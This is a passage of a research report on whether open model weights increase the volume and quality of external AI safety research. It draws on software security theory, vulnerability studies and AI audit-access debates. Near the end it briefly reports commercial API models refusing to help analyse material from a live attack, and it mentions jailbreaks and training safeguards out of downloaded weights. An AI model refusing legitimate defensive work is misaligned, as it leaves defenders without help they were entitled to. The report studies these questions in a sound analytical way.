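# Does Access to Model Weights Increase the Volume and Quality of External Safety Research?

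## The claim that open weights bring more and better outside safety research

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights can run the model, modify it and examine its internal computations. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and others keep their leading models' weights private. Outsiders can use these closed models only through a website or an API, a programming interface that takes inputs and returns outputs.

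Supporters' reasons for publishing weights include privacy, competition, cheaper products and external safety research, which is work on a model's flaws, risks or inner workings by people its developer does not employ. They argue that if anyone can study a model, more people will, and they will find more of its flaws and find them sooner. The argument comes from software, where programmers have debated it for nearly three decades.

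### Many eyes

Eric Raymond, an American programmer, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, his account of how volunteers built the Linux operating system. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he proposed that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

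Around 1991, Torvalds sometimes released more than one new version of the Linux kernel in a day, and his users tested each one. Raymond argued that extra users help because each one strains a program in a slightly different way, and a bug that baffles one person may be plain to another whose tools happen to suit it. Debuggers must talk to a coordinator but hardly to each other, so adding people creates little extra coordination work. They also select themselves, since anyone who has learned how the program works and written a plausible fix probably has something to offer. Torvalds corrected Raymond on one point, telling him that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

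Raymond's evidence for the law was Linux. He wrote that if the law were false, a system so complex, with so many contributors, should have collapsed at some point. This is weak evidence because it is one success with no similar closed system to compare it with, and it concerns bugs that users notice. A vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, may cause no problems until someone exploits it.

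Elias Levy, who moderated the security mailing list Bugtraq, replied to Raymond in 2000 with *Wide Open Source*, which Linux Today excerpted. In his example, Trusted Information Systems had shown customers the source code of its Gauntlet firewall, believing they would check its security themselves, but very few people outside the company ever reported a bug or vulnerability. "Nobody, it seems, is reading the source," Levy wrote. He added that attackers had found some holes in open source programs first, and that defenders learned of these only when the attackers' tools turned up on a compromised machine.

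Gauntlet is an imperfect example, because it was not open source at the time. Customers could read the code, but the company kept extensive rights over it, and people have less reason to work unpaid on a product that someone else controls. Still, the case shows that people can be allowed to read code and have little reason to do so. John Viega also wrote in Datamation that some people read code to find an attack that nobody else has, and they will not report what they find. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, later showed that under idealised conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

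A 2006 post on a Microsoft security blog made a different objection, that Raymond's rule is not limited to open code because it mentions testers and developers but not reading source. The post compared a hypothetical open project that has five core developers and about 20 users who help with the code to a closed one that has 50 developers and 50 testers. Each project has 500 active users. There is no reason to expect the open project to find and fix more bugs merely because it is open. Microsoft sells closed software and had an interest in making this argument, but the post's reading of Raymond seems right. It also applies to AI. Popular closed chatbots have vast numbers of users who put different demands on the model, and that part of the many-eyes argument does not require access to weights.

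### How the argument reached AI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has repeatedly made the comparison with software. In an earlier letter, which TIME reported, he argued that open AI would better avoid unintended harm because transparent systems can be scrutinized. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, he wrote that widely deployed open source systems have proved more secure "because more people can identify vulnerabilities", and announced that Meta would soon resume releasing some open models. More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which says that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that openness speeds up independent research on risks.

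The more technical documents tend to make more limited claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that releasing weights lets more people study a model and test it for vulnerabilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise lists a broader pool of evaluators among the benefits, and adds that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour. The claim that more people can study an open-weight model is well supported, but it doesn't establish how many do or what their work produces.

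The analogy with software is also imperfect in two ways. First, a programmer can sometimes spot a mistake by reading the code, but nobody can spot a flaw in a model by reading its weights. Finding one requires experiments and the computing power to run them. Second, a Linux user could send Torvalds a corrected line, but fixing a model usually means training it further or putting a filter around it. An outsider can do that to a downloaded copy and publish the result, but other copies stay the same until their owners replace them. The developer of a closed model can choose to change it for all users at once.

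### Open weights and open source

Many people, including Zuckerberg, call open-weight models "open source". Open source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and share it. An open-weight release contains the trained weights, often without the training data and code. TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) draws the same contrast. According to TIME, critics of Meta's Llama models also object that the usage restrictions in their licences depart from open source principles. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has not agreed on what "open source" means.

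Having only the weights limits the questions researchers can answer. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), open weights suffice for evaluating and comparing models, and for many questions in interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Questions about how training data shaped a behaviour often also require the data or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A researcher with the weights might therefore find the part of a network that produces a biased answer but not know what in the training caused it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also acknowledges that nobody can repeat the training from weights alone.

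### What each kind of access allows

An ordinary API gives researchers black-box access, meaning they can see only inputs and outputs. That is enough to run test questions, compare answers across groups of people, or look for jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum any auditor should have, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A company's product often includes filters and instructions that the weights alone lack, so someone who studies only the weights may miss what users actually encounter.

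Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reply in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so black-box testers must guess which ones matter. These testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. An API also lasts only as long as its owner maintains it. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on its standard API on January 14, 2027, after which outsiders will generally be unable to rerun old experiments on them.

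Some developers also offer a fine-tuning API. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, and safety researchers use it to look for harmful abilities that do not appear in normal use. With an API, the training happens on the developer's servers and on its terms, which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, considers too narrow for much research. The developer can also withdraw the service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

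White-box access also covers the weights, the activations (the signals inside the network as it handles an input) and the gradients, which measure how small changes would alter the output and so can guide an automated search for failures. A developer can give this access to outsiders of its choice without publishing the weights, or even letting them leave its servers. Casper and colleagues call the latter arrangement "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

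Few outsiders get that much access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who often have black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks to work. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who share non-public material usually write a separate contract for each case and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor whose report needs the company's approval is in a weaker position than their technical access alone would suggest.

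Downloaded weights remove those conditions. A researcher who has them needs no contract, works unobserved and can keep the same version indefinitely, but does need hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines costs less upfront, and small models run on a personal computer, but many people who may legally download the largest open-weight models cannot afford to run them.

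| What an outsider can do | Public API | Fine-tuning API | Private white-box access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Train the model further | No | On the developer's terms | Yes, within the agreement | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Study activations and gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study a model before its release | No | No | If the developer agrees | No |
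| Keep one version indefinitely | No | No | Only if the agreement allows | Yes |
| See training data and code | No | No | Only if the developer adds them | Only if the developer publishes them |

### From access to a fix

The many-eyes argument treats several stages as one, but any of them can fail even if the others succeed. People must have access in a form they can use. Some of them must then look, with enough skill to understand what they see. They must produce findings, some of which must be correct and important. Finally, somebody must fix the problem, and the fix must reach the copies that people use.

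Because the stages multiply, a loss at one can cancel a large gain at another. In an invented example, a release lets 100,000 people study a model, one in a thousand does so, and each of those 100 people reports one flaw a year. If a tenth of the reports are correct and important, the year yields ten useful findings. A private programme with 100 members, half of them active, yields 50 reports at the same rate. If three in ten of those are correct and important, the programme yields 15 useful findings. The release gave access to a thousand times as many people but produced a third fewer useful findings. Other figures would reverse the result, so the argument needs data at every stage.

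Volume and quality are separate measures. Volume here means the number of papers, flaw reports and active researchers. These counts can change independently, since one group may write ten papers while the number of researchers stays the same.

Quality has more parts than volume. A finding should be correct, and another team should be able to repeat it. It should concern a serious problem. A method that draws dangerous instructions out of a model matters more than one that makes it rude. The finding should apply to the strongest models, which tend to be closed, and not only to the small ones that fit on a university's machines. Developers should also act on it by changing a model, a safeguard or a test. Work can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a repeatable study of an old model may teach the developers of new ones nothing, and a jailbreak that a company patches within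 a day may never become a paper. Other kinds of openness also affect quality. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, stress that a rigorous science of open-weight risks depends on open research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

### Compared with what?

The effect of releasing a model's weights on safety research is the difference between the work people did and the work they would have done without the release, including people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. If 200 safety papers use a model in the year after its release, the release did not necessarily cause all 200. Some of the researchers would have written much the same paper about an older open-weight model. Others only sent prompts and could have used an API. A few might have obtained private access.

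The size of that difference depends on the alternative. Publishing weights will look very productive compared with no outside access at all. The technical advantage is smaller compared with a generous programme of private white-box access, and the remaining advantages are mostly independence, permanence and the number of people admitted. The tenth good open-weight model probably adds less than the first. Some research also addresses problems that openness itself creates, such as how to stop people from training the safeguards out of a downloaded model. These papers add to the volume of real safety research, but part of the need for them comes from the release.

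No single kind of evidence covers the whole claim. Theory can show what follows if more people search for flaws, or if searching becomes easier, but not whether either will happen. Records of software vulnerabilities describe real flaws over many years, but they include only flaws that someone found and reported, so a high count may reflect bad code or diligent readers. Counts of the models that papers use measure the volume of research but are weak evidence of cause.

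Studies of what happened after a release come closer to showing what would have happened without it, especially when they use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. This method depends on the two groups having followed similar trends beforehand. Experiments that give auditors different access to the same model can isolate what the access adds to their findings, but they can't show how many people would do safety research if the weights were public. If white-box tools help auditors in such an experiment, the result supports private access as much as publication. Attempts to replicate published results, or to apply them to stronger models, test quality directly, but only for existing work.

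## What theory predicts when finding flaws becomes easier

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson proved that, under the standard assumptions of reliability theory, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He published a fuller version in 2005 as *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. In both papers an open system is one in which finding a vulnerability takes less effort, so the argument is not limited to source code.

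### Why reliability grows slowly

Engineers who build safety-critical software have long known that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. A 1984 study of IBM mainframe software first noted the pattern. Anderson explained it with a reliability growth model, which describes how failures become rarer as people test a system and remove its bugs.

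Suppose a random test has probability r of triggering a particular bug. The chance that the bug survives t tests is about e^(−rt), so it adds r × e^(−rt) to the probability that the next test fails. (Anderson's main text omits the first r, but his appendix includes it.) After 1,000 tests, a bug with r = 1/10 is almost certainly gone, while a bug with r = 1/1,000,000 is almost certainly still there but seldom causes a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs with r close to 1/t, which here is 1/1,000.

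If the system has roughly as many bugs at each order of magnitude of rarity, the contributions add up to a simple formula:

failure rate ≈ K / t

In Anderson's model, a large system's failure rate after testing for time t is about K/t, so doubling the testing halves the failure rate. K is lower when the original code is better. The risk from any single bug falls exponentially with testing, but the failure rate of a large system falls more slowly because rarer bugs always remain. Anderson proves in an appendix that the failure rate cannot exceed a constant divided by t, and argues less rigorously that it stays near that limit for most of a large system's life.

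### Why the advantage cancels out

Without the source code, every bug is λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If the testers had the source and only the attackers lack it, the failure rate drops to K/(λt), so secrecy helps. But if the testers lacked it too, their t tests did only as much as t/λ tests with the source, and the failure rate would be λK/t for attackers who had the source. Attackers without it find bugs λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

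Suppose K is 10, λ is 5 and testers spend 10,000 hours on the system. If the system is open, an attacker can expect to search for 1,000 hours before finding a hole. If it is closed, the testers' 10,000 hours are worth only 2,000 hours of testing with the source code. An attacker with the source code could then expect to find a hole in 200 hours, but one without it takes five times as long, which is again 1,000 hours.

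However, the formula implies that testers find and remove K × ln λ more bugs in the open system, or about 16 in this example. Someone who counts flaw reports will therefore conclude that openness worked, even though a break-in takes just as long in both systems. The time is the same because the extra bugs are mostly ones that an attacker without source code would have struggled to find.

The theorem also holds the amount of testing fixed, whereas the many-eyes argument is mainly that publishing the source increases it. A rise in t does not cancel out, so if publication brings ten times as many honest testers, an attacker's expected search becomes ten times longer. But if it also brings ten times as many attackers, successful attacks are about as frequent as before. The benefit therefore depends on how many honest testers publication attracts relative to attackers, and on whether those testers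 report what they find.

Flaw counts are a poor guide to this as well. In the same example, ten times as many testers would find only about 23 more bugs in total (10 × ln 10), since each new bug is rarer than the last. In Anderson's model, the number of bugs found each year hardly depends on how many people are testing. He seems to have overlooked this when he compared Windows and Linux. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, and he inferred that Linux must have better code or more effective testers. His model predicts similar counts even if the code and the testers were equally good.

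### When the balance tips

The proof assumes that a system has enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think real systems meet these conditions. He wanted to direct attention to the departures from them, and he listed more than a dozen, including these:

- Delays matter because K/t describes a system that has settled down. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, an attacker can quickly look for places to use it in Linux's source code, but may need much longer to build a working version for Windows. Defenders are slow too. IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, and many customers put off installing patches that might break a working system.
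- Vendors may not want to fix a flaw, or to admit to one. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publication, and the company used up all of it on an internal dispute about which department was at fault.
- Hostile testers are more effective than paid evaluators. In the early 1990s Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, put a great deal of work into breaking the system.
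- Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K.
- New features bring new bugs, sometimes faster than testers remove the old ones.
- Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them. They are unlikely to study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as an enemy government might.
- Defenders may rely on each other to do the work, in which case they all do too little.

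Anderson's list omits one apparent exception. Commercial firms first test their software with access to the source, and this is the case in which secrecy helps. He expected tens of thousands of outside testers without source to far outweigh this early work, even if λ were as high as 100, but the result depends on how many hours each group works. Fifty employees who test for six months put in about 48,000 hours. If λ is 5, their work is worth 240,000 hours of testing without source, and 50,000 outsiders who spend 100 hours each (5 million hours in all) do far outweigh it. If λ is 100, the employees' work is worth 4.8 million hours, so the two groups contribute about equally, and a closed system would be noticeably harder to attack than an open one.

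Anderson thought that only data could show which departures matter most, and Guido Schryen later compared the vulnerability records of open and closed products.

### Rescorla's doubt

One of Anderson's examples heavily favours attackers. A system has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one bug. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of them, and will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker uses.

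In 2004 Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether real software is like this. Suppose that a well-meaning researcher discovers a flaw nobody else knows about. If the researcher announces it and the vendor issues a patch, attackers also learn of the flaw and can exploit every machine whose owner has not yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks P. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If an attacker does find it, users suffer a period of secret attacks, at cost S, followed by the public attacks once the flaw becomes known. Where p is the probability of rediscovery, announcing the flaw reduces the harm only if

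p × (S + P) > P

This condition is hard to meet. If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, p must exceed 91%. Even if they do equal damage, p must exceed 50%. Rescorla also assumed that attackers make every rediscovery, which favours announcing the flaw.

Rescorla estimated p from a public database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, the discovery rate should fall as the program ages. He found no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. His most favourable reading of 1,391 vulnerabilities gave them a half-life of about 2.5 years, but the supply might not have been shrinking at all. If the supply is practically endless, two people will rarely find the same flaw. He concluded that the data did not show enough benefit to justify the effort of finding and publishing vulnerabilities. He did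 not show that the effort was useless, and he acknowledged that his data were poor.

### How often people find the same flaw

Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, challenged both parts of this in 2005. On rediscovery, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* uses Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several people with finding the same flaw. Ozment checked which of them had worked independently, partly by writing to them. Microsoft credited someone for 182 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004, and at least 14 of these (7.7%) had two or three independent discoverers.

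This is probably an underestimate, because it includes only rediscoveries that happened while Microsoft was preparing a patch and that Microsoft chose to credit. Ozment also gave two reasons to expect overlap. Researchers use similar tools, and many people look for examples of a new class of flaw once someone describes it. His figure refutes the assumption that rediscovery is negligible, but it is far below the 50% or 91% in the examples above, so it does not by itself show that announcing flaws reduces harm.

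The other part of the dispute is whether the supply of flaws runs down. Ozment first studied this in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority, and soon replaced that analysis with a larger one, *Milk or Wine*, written with Schechter. *Milk or Wine* traced 140 vulnerabilities over 7.5 years and found that 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent, but slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and found that OpenBSD and the Firefox browser both became less vulnerable. OpenBSD is a favourable case, however, and *SoK*, by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), still describes depletion in general as an open question.

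Later estimates of rediscovery vary widely. According to CyberScoop, a RAND study put the rate at under 6% a year for about 200 flaws that their finders had kept private. The first version of the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) put it at 15 to 20%. Small annual rates add up if a flaw survives for long. At a constant 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery within ten years is 44%, and at 15% a year it is 80%.

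AI tools seem to have sharply increased how often different people find the same flaw. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who wrote that the Linux kernel's security list now gets duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. These are maintainers' impressions, and they cover people who report flaws, not attackers. But attackers can use the same tools, so it is reasonable to expect them to find many of the same flaws.

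Direct evidence also indicates that AI tools do not search at random. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models look for bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best configuration found 21% of those bugs. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs. Within a given type of bug, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. The study covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. If the pattern holds for security flaws, a thousand people running the same tool would find fewer distinct flaws than a thousand people searching independently, but they would be well placed to find what an attacker with that tool would find.

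Rescorla's argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2004, at least for flaws that AI tools can find. His other premise, that people are slow to install patches, has held up better. Lbath and colleagues note that installation has consistently lagged behind the fix. In large organisations, more than half a year can pass before nine in ten computers have the patched version of a program.

### How far this applies to AI models

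Anderson's formula assumes that a bug disappears once somebody finds it. A flaw in a language model is often only a tendency, because the model usually generates text with some randomness and the same prompt may produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) allows for this by counting a defence as effective when the probability of the harmful outcome is below a chosen threshold. Suppose that further training cuts a jailbreak's success rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000. A developer whose threshold is one in 500 would consider it fixed, but someone who automates 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

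The independence assumption also fits AI models poorly, because one jailbreak method can work for many harmful requests, and one change in training may block a whole family of methods. The closest case in Anderson's paper is the security processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs, which had attracted little outside attention for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A closed AI model could similarly look safe because few outsiders have examined it closely.

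Weights also probably don't help both sides by the same factor. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can often train its safeguards away without finding a flaw. But a closed model can hinder defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that when the AI company Hugging Face needed to analyse material from a live attack, commercial API models refused to help, so it turned to GLM 5.2, which it ran itself. The paper models the effect of withholding weights on different groups separately, and concludes that the evidence does not yet settle how long the delays are. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared AI agents at attacking and repairing software, and found that which side was stronger depended on the environment, the agent and the type of weakness. It studied flaws in software rather than in models, but its results are another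 reason to doubt that a single λ is enough.

The developer of a closed model also tests with full access to the weights while outsiders attack through an API, which is the case where secrecy helps. But some of a popular chatbot's many users try hard to break it, and the developer can watch them. It is hard to say which effect is larger without knowing λ for AI models.

The analogy with software is weakest when it comes to repair. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that outside researchers may jointly find more vulnerabilities in open-weight models, but stresses that nobody can recall the weights. Someone attacking ordinary software has to break into another person's copy, which the owner has a reason to patch, but someone misusing an open-weight model runs their own copy and will keep the vulnerable version. Publishing a flaw that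 enables misuse therefore helps attackers for as long as that model remains useful, while defenders can benefit only through later models or protections elsewhere. Publication is less of a problem for flaws that harm the people running the model, such as biased answers, because those people have a reason to replace it.

A closed model's developer can sometimes avoid this problem. Rescorla noted that his calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it, which is generally impossible with open source software. A company that serves its model through an API can do this, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it has fixed the flaw or done nothing.

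The defenders' gain from an open-weight release may therefore depend on whether findings apply to other models. Anderson's formula and Rescorla's inequality each deal with one system at a time, but Rescorla observed that several programs can share a flaw. Usually they inherited it from a common ancestor or included the same component, but occasionally different programmers made the same mistake. Models fine-tuned from the same released weights are like programs with a common ancestor, so they may well share its flaws. Models from different developers are more like programs by different programmers, but the developers use similar data and training methods, which should make shared mistakes more common than in software. If a jailbreak found on a small open-weight model also works on a leading closed one, the closed model's developer can fix it, but attackers can practice on the open model.

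Rescorla also limited his argument to the routine publication of new vulnerabilities of known types. He thought research into new types, automatic discovery and defences might well be worthwhile. Much AI safety research is of this second kind. An interpretability paper that explains why a training method makes models less honest could be more useful than many jailbreaks, even if it reports no new flaws.

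## Vulnerability records of open and closed software

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared the published vulnerabilities and patches of 17 widely used software packages, eight open source and nine closed. He knew of no earlier study that compared the two groups so broadly.

Schryen picked well-known products by hand and grouped them by function, rather than taking every program in the vulnerability database, because few people look for flaws in rarely used programs and many programs have no rival that does the same job. Four groups (web browsers, email clients, office suites and web servers) have one open and one closed product each. The database group has two of each. The open operating systems are Red Hat and Debian Linux, and the closed ones are Windows 2000, Windows XP and Mac OS X. Schryen left out Windows Vista because it was only two years old.

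For each package he counted the CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, from its release to the end of January 2009. He then worked out the average number of days between published flaws, whether they appeared at a steady rate, how severe they were on a standard scale from 0 to 10, and what share still had no patch by the end of February 2009. The extra four weeks allowed for vendors that release patches only on fixed days. These are his figures for the four simplest pairs:

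| Type | Package | Source | Published flaws | Average days between them | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2 | Open | 167 | 5.2 | 20.4% |
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 74 | 13.3 | 66.2% |
| Email | Thunderbird 1 | Open | 110 | 13.8 | 5.5% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | Closed | 23 | 120.7 | 65.2% |
| Web server | Apache 2 | Open | 80 | 40.6 | 26.3% |
| Web server | IIS 5 | Closed | 83 | 40.9 | 48.2% |
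| Office | OpenOffice 2 | Open | 19 | 63.2 | 21.1% |
| Office | Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 99 | 19.2 | 4.0% |

The two browsers came out six days apart, so their records cover almost the same period. Firefox had more than twice as many published flaws as Internet Explorer. But Mozilla had patched about 80% of Firefox's flaws, while Microsoft had patched only a third of Internet Explorer's, which left Internet Explorer with more unpatched flaws (49 against 34). Among the office suites, by contrast, Microsoft Office had five times as many published flaws as OpenOffice, but each suite had four unpatched flaws.

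Across the packages, the median share of vulnerabilities left unpatched was 17.6% for open software and 30.4% for closed. The closed figures vary far more, from 4% to 66%, and both extremes are Microsoft products. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open, although he thought open development seemed to prevent the worst patching records.

The unpatched share also leaves out how serious the remaining flaws are. In Internet Explorer the median severity was 9.3 for patched flaws and 5.0 for unpatched ones, and all six Microsoft products had a similar gap. Schryen suspected that Microsoft didn't consider the milder flaws worth the expense. He found no consistent pattern among the open packages. PostgreSQL, an open database, had only three unpatched flaws, but their median severity was 9.0.

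New flaws appeared at a roughly constant rate in 12 of the 17 packages, with no clear difference between open and closed ones. This fits Rescorla's suspicion that searching for flaws hardly reduces the number left, at least over a few years.

### Why the result does not show equality

Published flaws were somewhat less severe in the open packages. The typical median severity was 5.7, against 6.8 for closed packages, and the typical share of highly severe flaws (those that scored 7 or more) was about 30%, against 46%. Schryen reported that neither difference was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.11 for the medians and 0.06 for the shares, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value of 0.06 means that if open and closed packages did not differ, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

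That verdict is fragile because there are so few packages. The test he used amounts to comparing every open package with every closed one, which makes 72 pairings. By his figures, the closed package had the larger share of highly severe flaws in 56 of them. One of the 16 exceptions was Firefox (36.5%) against Microsoft's IIS web server (36.1%). If one of Firefox's 61 highly severe flaws had scored slightly below 7, IIS would have had the larger share, and the p-value would have dropped just below 0.05.

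Schryen's study was probably too small to detect a moderate difference in either direction. Its 17 packages are also not independent cases. Microsoft made six of the nine closed ones, Windows XP is a successor to Windows 2000, and Firefox and Thunderbird share much of their code, so even a significant result would have been fragile. The type of software seems to have mattered more than openness, since the typical median severity was 8.45 for office suites and 5.0 for web servers.

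Schryen's study also does not confirm Anderson's equivalence result, because that result is about how long an attacker must search for a flaw, and Schryen had no data on search times.

### What a count of published flaws measures

The number of published flaws in a program depends on how many flaws it has and what share of them people find and publish. Firefox had 167 published flaws and Internet Explorer had 74. If those were half of Firefox's flaws and a tenth of Internet Explorer's, Firefox had 334 flaws in total and Internet Explorer had 740. If the shares were reversed, Firefox had 1,670 and Internet Explorer had 148. The published counts alone therefore don't show which browser had more flaws.

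Schryen acknowledged this and warned against ranking the packages by days between flaws, because he couldn't adjust for each program's size or how attractive a target it was. Decisions about when to publish also affect the record. The first ten flaws in Oracle's 10g appeared in the database on a single day, nearly seven months after the product's release. Schryen thought people had probably known about them much earlier.

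Open projects can have gaps in their records too. Before version 2.2, OpenBSD's developers carried out an extensive security audit and repaired many vulnerabilities without reporting them, according to Ozment and Schechter. A count of published flaws would leave out those repairs.

More popular software may also attract more searching for vulnerabilities. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, examined the link between popularity and security in nearly 400,000 open source PHP packages. They cautioned that they could observe only reported security issues, which can show that software is insecure but generally can't show that it is secure.

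The same thing can happen within one program. In OpenBSD, the code added or changed in version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 in the original code. Version 2.4 introduced the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter thought that security code like this might contain more flaws, but that it probably also attracted more people looking for them.

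Counts of published jailbreaks for open-weight and closed AI models are hard to compare for the same reason. A higher count for open-weight models could mean that their safeguards are weaker, that more people tested them, or that testers of closed models more often reported their findings privately to the developer.

### How long flaws survive in open code

The age of a flaw shows how long readers had the chance to notice it. Ozment and Schechter dated each OpenBSD vulnerability by tracing it through older source code to the release that introduced it. They found a median lifetime of 2.6 years for the original flaws, which is a minimum because it covers only flaws reported by the end of the study. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found by then, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

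Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, but the decline is hard to interpret because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. Some of the decline could have come from people losing interest in old code.

Other open projects have had flaws that lasted much longer. In 2024 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, dealt with a flaw that was nearly 25 years old. It was curl's oldest, a logic mistake that the project's extensive automated testing had not caught. According to daily.dev's *A twenty five years old curl bug*, the median age of curl's security flaws when fixed is more than seven years.

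Schryen wrote that the OpenBSD lifetimes seem to refute Raymond. They count against the idea that publishing code is enough to make its flaws surface quickly, but they don't show that closed code does any better. Outsiders generally can't date flaws in a closed program this way because they can't see its old source code, so there is no matching figure for Windows. Raymond's claim also depended on "enough eyeballs", and nobody knows how many people were reading these parts of OpenBSD.

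A comparison between two open projects fits Raymond's view somewhat better. Shi and colleagues found that vulnerabilities had a shorter average lifetime in Firefox than in OpenBSD. They suggested this was because Firefox has a much larger developer community, releases several test versions and has a mature bug-tracking system. Part of the difference may come from the records, which cover 22 years of OpenBSD but only nine of Firefox, leaving less time for old Firefox flaws to surface. Firefox was still not the safer program, because it had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code and they were easier to exploit. Attackers could generally reach them remotely without logging in.

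### Authors and reviewers

Much of the other research, including most of the work since 2015 described here, examines open projects without comparing them with closed ones. It therefore neither confirms nor overturns Schryen's result, but it helps test whether more people means fewer flaws.

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, contrasted Raymond's law with the worry that a project can have "too many cooks in the kitchen". In their study of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives percentages for the same comparison, based on vulnerabilities reported up to February 2010. It found vulnerabilities in 44.4% of the files with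 nine or more developers and 2.9% of the rest, a ratio of about 15.

Few files had that many developers, and they accounted for only 9.5% of the vulnerable files, or about 27 out of 284. But the pattern also appeared outside Linux. In PHP, vulnerable files had an average of six developers, compared with one for other files. In Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, the averages were six and three.

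These figures don't show that having more developers caused the vulnerabilities. Vulnerable files in the Linux kernel had also been changed an average of 14.2 times, against 4.0 for other files, so the number of developers partly reflects how much the code was changing. Important files may also attract more developers and more people looking for flaws.

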